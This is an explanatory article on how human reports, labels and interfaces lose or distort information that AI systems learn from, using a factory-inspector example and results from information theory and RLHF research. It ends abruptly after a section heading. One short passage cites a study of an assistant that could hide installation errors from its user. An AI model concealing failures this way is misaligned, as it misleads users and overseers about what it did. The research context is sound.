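# Information loss and distortion in AI systems that learn from noisy human reports and interfaces

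## How the world reaches an AI system through people

AI systems learn much of what they know second-hand. People write sentences, choose labels, fill in forms and give instructions, and the system has to use these to infer facts about the machines, patients, events or wishes behind them. People's reports omit some differences in the world, and some of what they include is easy to misread. Researchers who study information loss and distortion try to determine how closely the resulting picture can match the world, and what would improve the match. This matters for AI in particular because developers use human reports to teach a system both what the world is like and what people want it to do. Here, "reporter" means any person or group whose statements, labels or choices an AI learns from.

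### What present systems take from people

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers on an enormous body of text until it predicts well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

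OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of training material: the public internet, data from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the datasets at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words, and their counterparts in images, audio and video). The company also increasingly uses synthetic data, but the models that generate it first learned from human material.

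Several theorists interpret web text as a collection of human reports. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence in a text collection as a sample that depends on what the people of a society saw and did, none of which the model observes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that a language model imitates the compressed picture of the world that people reason with, not the world itself. These are interpretations rather than measurements, but they fit how the text came about, since someone had to notice something and think it worth writing down before a model could read about it. People keep reporting after training. A user who types "the printer is broken, fix it" supplies a claim about the world and a wish, and the model often has little other information.

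Some data reaches an AI system without a person reporting it. Cameras and thermometers produce readings, a program either runs or crashes, and an AI that can act may try something and observe the result. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort training methods by how much continuing human input they need. In the methods that need the most, a person supplies an answer or a judgment for every training item. Methods that need less use a reward model or a written rubric to apply human standards to many items at once. In those that need even less, the training signal comes from test results, formal proof checkers, game outcomes or the model's own confidence, and eventually the system generates its own tasks.

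This approach has helped AI systems make a lot of progress in mathematics and programming. Yang and colleagues describe its limits: people still wrote many of the tests, rules and reference answers, a model that trains on its own confidence can reinforce its mistakes, and creative writing can't be checked with a test suite.

### One machine, from the factory floor to the database

In a hypothetical factory, 100 of the 1,000 machines are faulty. An AI plans the repairs, but it has no sensors on the factory floor and learns about the machines only from a human inspector's reports. Machine 417 has a cracked housing, and the AI can learn of the crack only if the inspector reports it.

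The inspector must judge the machine's state after seeing only its outside, in the available light and for a limited time. This is called partial observability. Software users have the same problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs drivers and can send error messages to a place where the user never looks. A log without errors may then mean that the assistant did nothing, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the failure.

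Then she has to decide whether the dark line she saw is a crack or a scratch. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* treats searching and deciding as the two hardest steps in inspection, and searching as the more error-prone. It gives typical error rates of 20% to 30% for all but the simplest tasks, with misses much more common than false alarms. That range goes back to work from 1975, but a later experiment suggests it is still reasonable. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that 82 inspectors examined 140 precision parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, against an industry average of about 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones, which is unusually many.

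The inspector's report may differ from her conclusion, and *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models reaching a conclusion and reporting it as separate bottlenecks. She may forget the crack, keep quiet because her manager would prefer not to hear about it, or lie. She may also think it too ordinary to mention, which is a source of reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true and how often people mention it. Instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design also shift people's preference labels, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

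The interface then limits what a person can report. A form with one box for "OK" and one for "faulty" can't record a remark like "probably fine, but listen for a rattle". The record can also differ from what the person chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. In 91% of those trials they did not notice, and many justified the choice they had not made.

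Wu made the swaps deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real interfaces scramble an answer. It does suggest that the reporter can't be relied on to catch the error when one does. Wu cites a real case, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

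In the end the AI receives a single entry, "417: OK", and has to work out how much to trust it.

### What a report is worth

Everything between the machine and the entry makes up the channel. A full account of it would have to include the lighting, the inspector's eyesight and the layout of the form, but for the AI's purposes a much shorter description will do: the probability of each report given each state. Suppose the inspector marks 80% of faulty machines as faulty, which is about the industry average for real inspectors, and wrongly marks 5% of sound ones. On average the reports then come out like this:

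| | Marked faulty | Marked OK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound machines | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Before any report arrives, the AI should give each machine a 10% chance of being faulty. That is the prior probability. The posterior probability is what the chance becomes after the report, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(faulty | marked faulty) = (0.80 × 0.10) / 0.125 = 0.64

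So a machine marked "faulty" has a 64% chance of being faulty, and one marked "OK" still has about a 2.3% chance (20 out of 875). These probabilities depend heavily on the channel. The weapons inspectors caught more faults but rejected 35% of good parts, and with their error rates a "faulty" mark would be correct only about 21% of the time.

The AI has no access to the table, so it relies on an observation model, which is its own assumption about how reports depend on the state of the world. The assumption may be explicit, as a table of error rates, or implicit in a training method. Standard RLHF has an implicit one. According to Lang and colleagues, the usual analysis assumes that people see everything relevant and are more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger.

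Error rates like those in the table also don't show whether errors are random or systematic. If the inspector's 20 misses come from moments of inattention scattered across the floor, they are random, and an equally good colleague who checks independently would find about 16 of them. But if all 20 are machines whose cracks lie behind a guard plate that nobody removes, the errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern that every inspector repeats. A hundred more inspections of the same kind would find none of the 20.

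### Loss and distortion

Of the 875 machines marked "OK", 20 are faulty, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 855. Because of this information loss, a more intelligent AI with the same records could do no better than give each of the 875 machines a 2.3% chance of being faulty.

Distortion is a false picture that comes from a wrong observation model. An AI that treats the inspector as infallible will count 125 faulty machines where there are 100, send mechanics to 45 sound ones, and put the risk for every unmarked machine at zero. These errors are avoidable with the same records. An AI that knew the inspector's error rates could work out that 10% of the machines are faulty, even if it had never been given that figure. If x machines are faulty, the inspector should mark 0.80x + 0.05(1,000 − x) machines on average, and setting this equal to 125 gives x = 100.

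However, an infallible inspector in a factory with 125 faulty machines would also produce 125 marks, so we cannot tell from the count alone which observation model is right. We need other evidence, such as what a mechanic finds by taking a few machines apart.

The two problems often occur together. Say the inspector skips a row of 50 machines and marks them all "OK". Her reports on that row carry no information, so an AI that knew she had skipped it would keep its prior of 10% for each machine, while one that didn't know would lower it to 2.3% and send nobody to look.

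*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes language as a lossy channel, in which many states of the world can lead to much the same sentence and a learner has to infer the state from the sentence. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove exactly what information preference labels lose when annotators must pick answer A or answer B and the records do not show who gave which label. An even split could mean that every annotator wavers and picks at random, that half of them firmly prefer A and the other half B, or that everyone would rather have said "neither" and tossed a coin.

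A developer would want to respond differently in each case (average out the noise, serve the two camps separately, or ask a better question), but the labels are the same in all three, so collecting more of them will not help. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary modelling mistake, because the learner can have the label frequencies exactly right and still be unable to tell the cases apart. A different channel helps. Asking the same person twice reveals the firm split, an option to abstain reveals the "neither", and both are needed to distinguish all three cases. They tested this only on synthetic data built to match the proofs, which seems reasonable for a theorem about what information a channel can carry.

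The best illustration of distortion comes from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). They simulated people with various biases and had a learner infer their goals from their behaviour. When the learner assumed that people are rational apart from random slips, a common default, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But it often learned more from biased behaviour than it would have from perfectly rational behaviour if it had the right model of the bias.

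In their driving example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if she cares a lot about speed and stays in her lane if she cares less. Because this bias affects her driving in a regular way, a learner that knows about it can use it to infer her preference.

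Chan and colleagues used simulated people and gave the learner the correct model of how they behave. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a theoretical paper on inferring goals from behaviour, argues that nobody will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in some narrow domains. Chan and colleagues also simulated learners that assumed the right kind of human bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases these still did better than the default.

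### Facts and wants

The inspector reports facts about machine 417, so anyone who doubts her can in principle open it and look. A person's goals are harder to check. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulations. To grade an inference about a real person's goals, the experimenter would already need to know those goals, and would have to learn them from the same sort of behaviour or self-report.

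Survey researchers have found for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the same sometimes happens when annotators judge harm, neutrality or other matters of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators are not necessarily right, but this is a large change from a step that many projects skip. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels probably do reflect stable preferences where one answer is plainly better.

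A single action can also reflect both what a person believes and what she wants. Suppose the form has a "keep running" box and the inspector ticks it for machine 417. She may think the machine is sound, or she may know about the crack but care more about this week's output. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained a character's choice of where to eat without knowing the character's tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate. They ranked both false beliefs and preferences as more likely explanations than inconsistency over time, and the paper's model ranked the same explanations highest. The inspector's tick is ambiguous in the same way. If the AI wrongly assumes that she saw the crack, it will conclude that the factory is willing to run cracked machines.

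## Measuring how much information is lost

Before the AI reads "417: OK", the inspector, the form and anyone who copied the report may each have lost some information about machine 417. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) founded information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures such losses. Shannon studied noise on communication lines, but the same formulas apply to an inspector's reports.

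### Bits of uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is before any report arrives. Learning that an event of probability p has happened is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit and an event with a one-in-eight chance is worth three. Entropy is the average of this over everything that could happen. For a machine with a 10% chance of being faulty it comes to:

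H = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

That is less than half the uncertainty of a coin toss, because "sound" is already a good guess. Entropy also limits compression, so an exact record of all 1,000 machines takes at least about 469 binary digits on average, whatever the encoding.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a report reduces uncertainty about the machine's state. If X is the state and Y is the report, then I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of the state that remains after the report.

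Suppose the inspector now works in poor light and misjudges 20% of the faulty machines and 20% of the sound ones. She marks 80 of the faulty machines and 180 of the sound ones. A marked machine then has a 31% chance of being faulty (80 of 260), which leaves 0.890 bits of uncertainty. An unmarked one has a 2.7% chance (20 of 740), which leaves 0.179 bits. The weighted average is 0.364 bits, so her reports provide 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits per machine.

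An inspector who is right 80% of the time removes only 22% of the uncertainty about whether a machine is faulty. In good light, she missed just as many faults but wrongly marked only 5% of the sound machines as faulty, and her reports supplied 0.214 bits per machine, or about 46% of the uncertainty. False alarms lose so much information here because sound machines outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

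If a clerk then types the inspector's reports into the database and miscopies 10% of them at random, an entry is wrong when exactly one of the two people makes a mistake. This happens 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, and the information falls to 0.064 bits. The clerk's error rate is half the inspector's, but the copying still loses almost 40% of the information in the inspector's reports.

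A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can carry per use under any mix of inputs. The inspector in poor light has a capacity of 0.278 bits per report, which she would reach if half of the machines were faulty. If only 10% are faulty, the factory gets 0.105 bits per report.

### Why later processing cannot restore the loss

According to the data processing inequality, if the clerk's entry Z depends on the machine X only through the inspector's report Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so the entry contains no more information about the machine than the report does. Someone who has both the report and the entry knows no more about the machine than she would from the report alone, because the clerk based the entry on the report, and any slips the clerk made have nothing to do with the machine. Taking the report away, so that she has only the entry, can't improve her knowledge.

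An AI that reads the database is one more step in the chain, so its conclusions can carry at most 0.064 bits about each machine, whatever it computes from the entries. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) sums this up as "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it", and adds that a channel may create information of another kind. Here, the clerk's slips make the entries less predictable than the inspector's reports (0.891 bits of entropy against 0.827), but the extra information is about the clerk, not the machines.

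The AI can get past the 0.064-bit limit only by using information from outside the entries, such as the machines' repair histories or the fact that old machines crack more often. Its conclusions then no longer depend on the machines only through the entries, which is the condition the inequality requires.

Recent work on learners with limited computing power may seem to contradict this. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games, without any human data, although by classical measures this added almost no new information. They define a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and this measure can rise through computation alone. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar measure, predictive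 V-information, which also accounts for the observer's modelling power and can likewise violate the classical inequality.

However, enough computing will find the best moves in a game because the rules determine them, whereas the entry "417: OK" doesn't determine whether machine 417 is cracked. If the factory encrypted its database with a short secret key, the entries would look like noise to almost any reader. Decrypting them would make them useful, but a reader with the key would still get only 0.064 bits per machine. A stronger AI may therefore get more out of the same records than a weaker one, up to that limit.

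### When one source beats another

Counting bits is one way to compare two sources. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in the early 1950s, asking when one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives his theorem as three equivalent conditions:

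- Adding noise to the better source reproduces the worse one. Statisticians call this garbling.
- Any strategy that someone could carry out with the worse source is also possible with the better one.
- Every decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well with the better source, whatever the prior and whatever the costs of mistakes.

Garbling never helps, since anyone with the clean reports could add the noise herself. The converse, which is more surprising, is that if no amount of noise turns source A into source B, then B is better for some decision.

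The inspector's reports are better than the clerk's entries in this sense, but many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Say the factory can hire Ada or Boris. Ada marks a machine only when she is certain it is faulty, so she never marks a sound one, but she catches only half of the faults. Boris marks anything suspicious, so he catches every fault but also marks half of the sound machines. Stripping a machine down costs $100 and always finds and fixes any fault.

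| | Ada | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines marked | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Sound machines marked | 0 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Information per machine | 0.186 bits | 0.093 bits |
| Lowest total cost if a missed fault costs $300 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Lowest total cost if a missed fault costs $10,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 |

When faults are cheap, the factory should strip the 50 machines Ada marked and accept the other 50 faults. Boris's 550 marks aren't worth acting on. When faults are expensive, the machines Ada left unmarked are still too risky to run, so the factory would have to strip all 1,000. With Boris's marks, it can leave 450 machines alone because he has cleared them for certain. The factory should therefore hire Boris when faults are expensive, even though Ada supplies twice as many bits.

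QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains why a comparison in bits can't show that one source is better than another in Blackwell's sense. The better source must reduce average uncertainty at least as much as the other on every concave measure, meaning every measure on which evidence never increases uncertainty on average, and entropy is only one of these.

A source can separate every pair of states better than another source and still fail Blackwell's test. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, constructed an example with three states and two signals. In factory terms, two warning lamps each show red or green depending on whether a machine is sound, cracked or overheated. Lamp P shows red 50%, 80% and 20% of the time in these three states, and lamp Q shows red 50%, 60% and 27% of the time. P's figures are further apart for every pair of states. But noise that turns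 P's 80% into 60% and leaves 50% unchanged must also turn 20% into 40%, and Q's figure is 27%. No garbling of P therefore gives Q, so Q is better for some decision. Liu proved that this stays true however many independent readings are taken from each lamp, which disproved a conjecture about large samples.

Economists have looked for orders that rank more pairs of sources. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) calls Blackwell's order severely partial and turns to the Lehmann order, which compares sources only on decisions with a regular shape (for example, where a deeper crack never favours a milder repair). *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) ranks some pairs that Blackwell's order can't, by considering a decision-maker who sees the whole long-run distribution of reports and prepares for the worst state of the world that fits it.

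van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, keeps all the decisions and restricts the user instead, who may apply only some decision rules. This is realistic, since laws and company policies often forbid certain ways of using data. Noise still never helps such a user, provided the restriction concerns how actions depend on the true state of the world. But a restriction can make a decent source worthless.

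To put van Rooyen's example in the factory, suppose the machines stand in two halls of equal size and half of them are faulty. One inspector is wrong 10% of the time in both halls. Another is never wrong in the north hall and wrong 20% of the time in the south hall, so her average is also 10%. The factory adopts a rule that a faulty machine must have the same chance of repair in either hall, and so must a sound one. Fairness researchers call this equalized odds. If the AI sees the marks but not the halls, it can still use the first inspector's marks and be wrong 10% of the time. Any use of the second inspector's marks favours one hall, because faulty machines in the north always get a mark and those in the south often don't. The AI has to ignore her and will be wrong half of the time. Recording the hall beside each mark would help, since the AI could then flip a fifth of the north hall's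 marks and be wrong 20% of the time in both. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computing, which real systems also face, to future work.

All of these guarantees require the user to interpret the reports correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) examines a broad class of updating rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the report. Within that class, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps with at least one decision. An AI that misinterprets reports may gain nothing from more informative ones, and might do worse.

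### From lost bits to mistakes

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the reasoning. Someone has guessed which of M options is true and is wrong with probability P. To clear up the remaining uncertainty, first ask whether the guess was right, which resolves at most H₂(P) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If it was wrong, M − 1 options remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most H₂(P) + P × log₂(M − 1). When all the options are equally likely, a slightly looser version is easier to use, with I for the information the guess carries about the truth:

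P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose one of the 1,000 machines is leaking, each is equally likely to be the one, and the AI may ask five yes-or-no questions. Five answers carry at most 5 bits, and identifying the machine takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, so the AI will name the wrong machine at least 1 − 6/9.97 = 40% of the time. The actual error rate is about 97%, because five answers can form only 32 patterns and the AI can therefore name at most 32 different machines.

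Fano's inequality therefore gives a lower bound, which is sometimes very low. It is useful because it also covers noisy answers, for which this sort of counting helps much less. If 20% of the answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.278 bits. Naming the right machine 90% of the time takes about 8 bits, so the AI needs at least 29 questions, however well it chooses them.

The looser version is useless when there are only two options, as Scarlett and Cevher warn, because the floor it gives is never above zero. Machine 417 is either faulty or sound, and with the inspector in poor light, the exact version gives a floor of about 7% on the error rate, while the best achievable rate is 10%. Even a marked machine is more likely to be sound than faulty, so an AI that must choose one answer should always choose "sound", as it would with no reports. The 0.105 bits never change its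 guess, but they help it decide which machines to check first.

### The alignment bottleneck

Cao applies Fano's inequality to feedback about what people want. In this model, a person has a target U (what she really wants), forms a judgement H, and gives feedback Y within a context S. The AI sees only Y and S.

Cao defines a capacity for each step. Cognitive capacity is the most information that the judgement can carry about the target in a given context, and articulation capacity is the most that the feedback can carry about the judgement. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about the target than the smaller of the two. If someone has a detailed sense of what is wrong with an answer but only a thumbs-down button to express it, articulation capacity is the smaller. Cao averages the smaller capacity in each context over all contexts to get a total capacity,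 C.

To get a lower bound on mistakes, Cao imagines M equally likely targets, each with an action that suits it. The right action costs at most ε and acting on the wrong target costs at least ε + Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss, or risk, then has a floor. Measured in bits:

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

For instance, suppose the factory's managers have one of 1,024 possible repair policies in mind, any wrong policy counts as a complete failure (ε = 0 and Δ = 1), and their feedback carries 3 bits. The AI will get the policy wrong at least 1 − 4/10 = 60% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take at least 8 bits, and each doubling of the number of possible policies adds 0.9 bits to this minimum.

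The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the risk below this floor. In the model, each label concerns a fresh target, and the AI must act on that target with only one piece of feedback about it. The AI can learn from labels on other targets how people's feedback relates to their wishes, and with enough of them it may learn the channel perfectly, but it still has only 3 bits about the target it must act on. In the same way, a thousand reports on other machines could reveal the inspector's error rates and leave the AI as unsure as before about machine 417.

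Cao also gives an upper bound on the risk, based on how far training moves a model away from its starting assumptions. The paper limits that movement to about C per label, where C is the capacity in natural units. Substituting this limit into the bound leaves a term √(C/2) that doesn't shrink as labels are added. At a capacity of 2 natural units (2.9 bits), the upper bound reaches the worst possible loss. Unless training moves the model much less than Cao's limit allows, only the lower bound is informative.

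### Whether asking again escapes the bound

Much real feedback doesn't fit the assumption that every label has a new target. A company that collects 50,000 labels to teach a model its policy on medical advice has one target and 50,000 pieces of evidence about it. Scarlett and Cevher show that when observations of the same target are independent once the target is fixed, their joint information can be as large as the sum of the information in each. In the example with 1,024 policies, three answers of 3 bits each could bring the floor down to 1 − 10/10 = 0. Repeated reports from the factory's inspector also add information. In poor light, one report supplies 0.105 of the original 0.469 bits, two independent reports supply 0.190, and five supply 0.341.

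*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at about 1 to 2 bits per comparison. It derives a minimum number of comparisons needed for alignment, which grows in proportion to the gap between the distinctions an AI can draw and those a human can. The paper has no fixed limit that more comparisons cannot overcome. It presents the result as a prediction about how the number of comparisons scales, because nobody knows the size of the gap for a large language model.

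However, repeating a question only helps if each answer brings new evidence. Suppose a manager misjudged a policy once and now answers from memory. Asking her ten times will reveal her judgement clearly, but the ten answers together can't carry more information about the right policy than that judgement does. So repeated questions can overcome a narrow interface, but they overcome limited judgement only if she thinks afresh each time and makes different mistakes. If everyone who is asked shares the same mistake, more answers will just make the AI more confident in it.

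Cao's claim about labels is therefore correct for one-off requests, where each user wants something different and says so once, but not for a stable policy or a regular user's lasting tastes.

The bound also depends on the set of targets. Cao chooses targets that are equally likely and hard to tell apart, as is usual in such proofs, so the result shows only that some set of wishes is hard to learn, which may not be true of people's actual wishes. A model trained on a large part of the internet already has a lot of information about what people tend to want. If this information narrows the 1,024 policies down to 16 equally likely ones, the lower bound falls to zero with the same 3 bits of feedback.

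The floor can also be tiny when a nearly correct answer has a small loss. Cao gives the example of ranking items, where the loss is the share of misordered pairs. Two different rankings of ten items may disagree on only one of the 45 pairs, so if every possible ranking counts as a target, the floor can never exceed about 2%. A set of rankings chosen to be further apart would give a stronger bound.

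C is fixed only while the context and the interface stay the same. Letting people rank ten answers or write a comment raises the articulation capacity, and Cao recommends such redesigns. Unlike Shannon's capacity, C also depends on how likely each target is, so a value from one task may not hold for another. Measured human bit rates might offer a starting point, but Cao lists estimating these capacities in real settings as future work. Without those estimates, the formula can show which changes would help, but it can't give the error floor of any actual system.

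### What bits leave out

Counting bits doesn't measure how important the information is. If half of the machines are blue and half are green, colour has an entropy of one bit per machine. A fault that makes one machine in 1,000 explode has an entropy of only 0.011 bits per machine. A form that records the colour but omits the fault would keep 99% of the information by this count.

Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of an error. The inspector in poor light marks 260 machines when 100 are faulty. A colleague who catches 30% of the faults and never marks a sound machine makes only 30 marks. The two supply almost the same information, 0.105 bits per machine for the inspector and 0.106 for the colleague, but anyone who took the marks at face value would overestimate the number of faulty machines in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

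The measure does not depend on whether reports are true. An inspector who writes "faulty" for every sound machine and "OK" for every faulty one supplies the full 0.469 bits, as much as a perfect inspector. An AI that knows she does this can reverse her reports and recover the state of every machine, but one that trusts her will strip down the 900 sound machines and leave the 100 faulty ones running.

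## Narrow channels and how far intelligence can make up for them

Cao's lower bound on mistakes depends on the capacity of human feedback, which Cao left for others to measure. Neuroscientists have measured a related quantity, the rate at which people turn what they know and perceive into actions. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

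### How fast people can report

Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, given the text before it, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task, so it excludes how hard the typist presses each key, which doesn't change the text.

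Other skills give similar rates. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder in blindfolded solving memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is 18 bits per second, and the record for random binary digits is 5 bits per second.

For the senses, Zheng and Meister start from a single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, which can transmit about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Much of this is repetitive, since neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, so comparing it with human output exaggerates how much useful knowledge people fail to pass on. But even after the retina has compressed the signal, the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, ten million times what the typist produces. If the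 inspector looks at machine 417 for a minute, the cones in one of her eyes can transmit nearly 100 billion bits, but her report of "OK" or "faulty" contains at most one.

Estimates for speech are higher. Zheng and Meister cite an analysis of recordings in 17 languages that gave 39 bits per second, but they consider this too high because it leaves in much of the redundancy of language. A lecturer speaking 160 words a minute, at one bit per character, conveys only 13 bits per second. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The lower figures are the relevant ones here because an AI that learns from reports gets little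 of the information the inspector processes unconsciously, such as that used for balance.

At 10 bits per second for eight hours a day, one person can supply this much in a year:

10 × 3,600 × 8 × 365 = 105 million bits, or about 13 megabytes

That is about the size of four photographs from a phone. At the higher figure for speech it would be 51 megabytes.

A direct connection to the brain might not help much. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, because perception and thought are about as slow as typing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is less certain, because the existing measurements come from people using their bodies on fixed tasks and don't show whether the brain has a faster stream of plans or ideas. However, Jiang points out that an implant may pick up a word the person considered and rejected,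 so the person would still need time to confirm what they meant.

### What each kind of answer can carry

Most feedback interfaces use only a small part of this capacity. People pointing with a mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, but a form with two buttons gets at most one bit from each click.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, tried richer questions. In some, crowdworkers picked the most positive of several words and labelled it as positive or negative. In others, they ranked all the words and marked where the positive ones ended. The number of possible answers sets the maximum information. Picking from four words and labelling the choice allows 8 answers, or 3 bits. Ranking four words and placing the dividing line allows 24 × 5 = 120 answers, or 6.9 bits. (Martín-Urcelay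 and colleagues list 4.3 bits for this case, but their own formula gives 6.9.)

The times in the table come from their response-time model, which they fitted to answers from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. The last row uses Zheng and Meister's expert typist.

| Answer | Most bits per answer | Seconds | Most bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 0.46 |
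| Rank four words and divide them | 6.9 | 17.3 | 0.40 |
| Rank ten words and divide them | 25.3 | 43.8 | 0.58 |
| Type a 100-character comment | about 100 | 10 | about 10 |

The comparison overstates the advantage of typing. The typist was copying a finished text and didn't have to think of what to write, and some of the 100 bits reflect only the choice of wording. Even so, a comment like "the second paragraph invents a source" gives an AI information that would take many thumbs-down clicks to convey.

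Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested whether the extra bits help by training a program to sort words into positive and negative, using annotators simulated from existing human ratings. The program reached 75% accuracy after about 1,310 labels, 468 picks from four words, or 191 rankings of four words. Multiplying each count by the maximum bits per answer gives 1,310, 1,404 and 1,319 bits, so the program needed nearly the same amount of information each way. Richer questions take longer to answer, so they reduce the total time by less than they reduce the number of answers. At the response times in the table, the program would need about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of picking or 55 of ranking.

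### Ties and inattention

Unlike simulated annotators, a real person who has to rank ten words every 44 seconds might get bored and stop reading them carefully. According to the economic theory of rational inattention, people check less when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies this theory to the comparisons used in RLHF.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a score and the odds that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores. Xing multiplies this gap by the attention that the judge pays to it:

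log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × gap

The default covers habits such as choosing the first answer. If the default is zero and the judges split 50–50, then attention × gap is also zero. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much better for a reason that nobody noticed. For example, two repair plans may read equally well although one leaves the cracks behind the guard plate unrepaired. Saravanan and colleagues showed that an even split can come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, but here all the judges want the same thing and would agree if they looked closely.

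A nearly even split is ambiguous too. A gap of 0.2 with an attention of 1 and a gap of 2 with an attention of 0.1 both lead judges to choose the better answer 55% of the time. More labels would estimate the 55% more precisely, but even unlimited labels from this channel could not separate the two cases, so the gap is not identifiable.

Inattention also makes labels less informative. For small gaps, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better is proportional to 1/(attention² × gap²), so halving attention quadruples the number needed. In both of the 55% cases, a learner given the judges' attention level would need at least 82 labels to keep the risk of choosing the wrong answer below 5%. With full attention to the gap of 2, the minimum would be 2 labels.

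If judges' attention varies between comparisons, a reward model can get the ranking wrong even when most judges are right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, where A is the best and C the worst. With one choice of numbers, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because they pay much more attention to the difference between B and C. The Bradley–Terry model fits a single score to each answer, and B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

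Real votes show weak signs of this. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers, Xing found that no set of scores could fully explain 15,001 votes on 32 models. The mismatch was small but larger than chance would normally produce (p = 0.008), and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused it.

In the 31,854 trials of Xing's other dataset, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Recording response times on an annotation platform could therefore provide information that more labels would not. The times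 may be harder to interpret for long documents, where a quick answer could mean that the difference was obvious or that the judge didn't read to the end.

### How many bits people may need to supply

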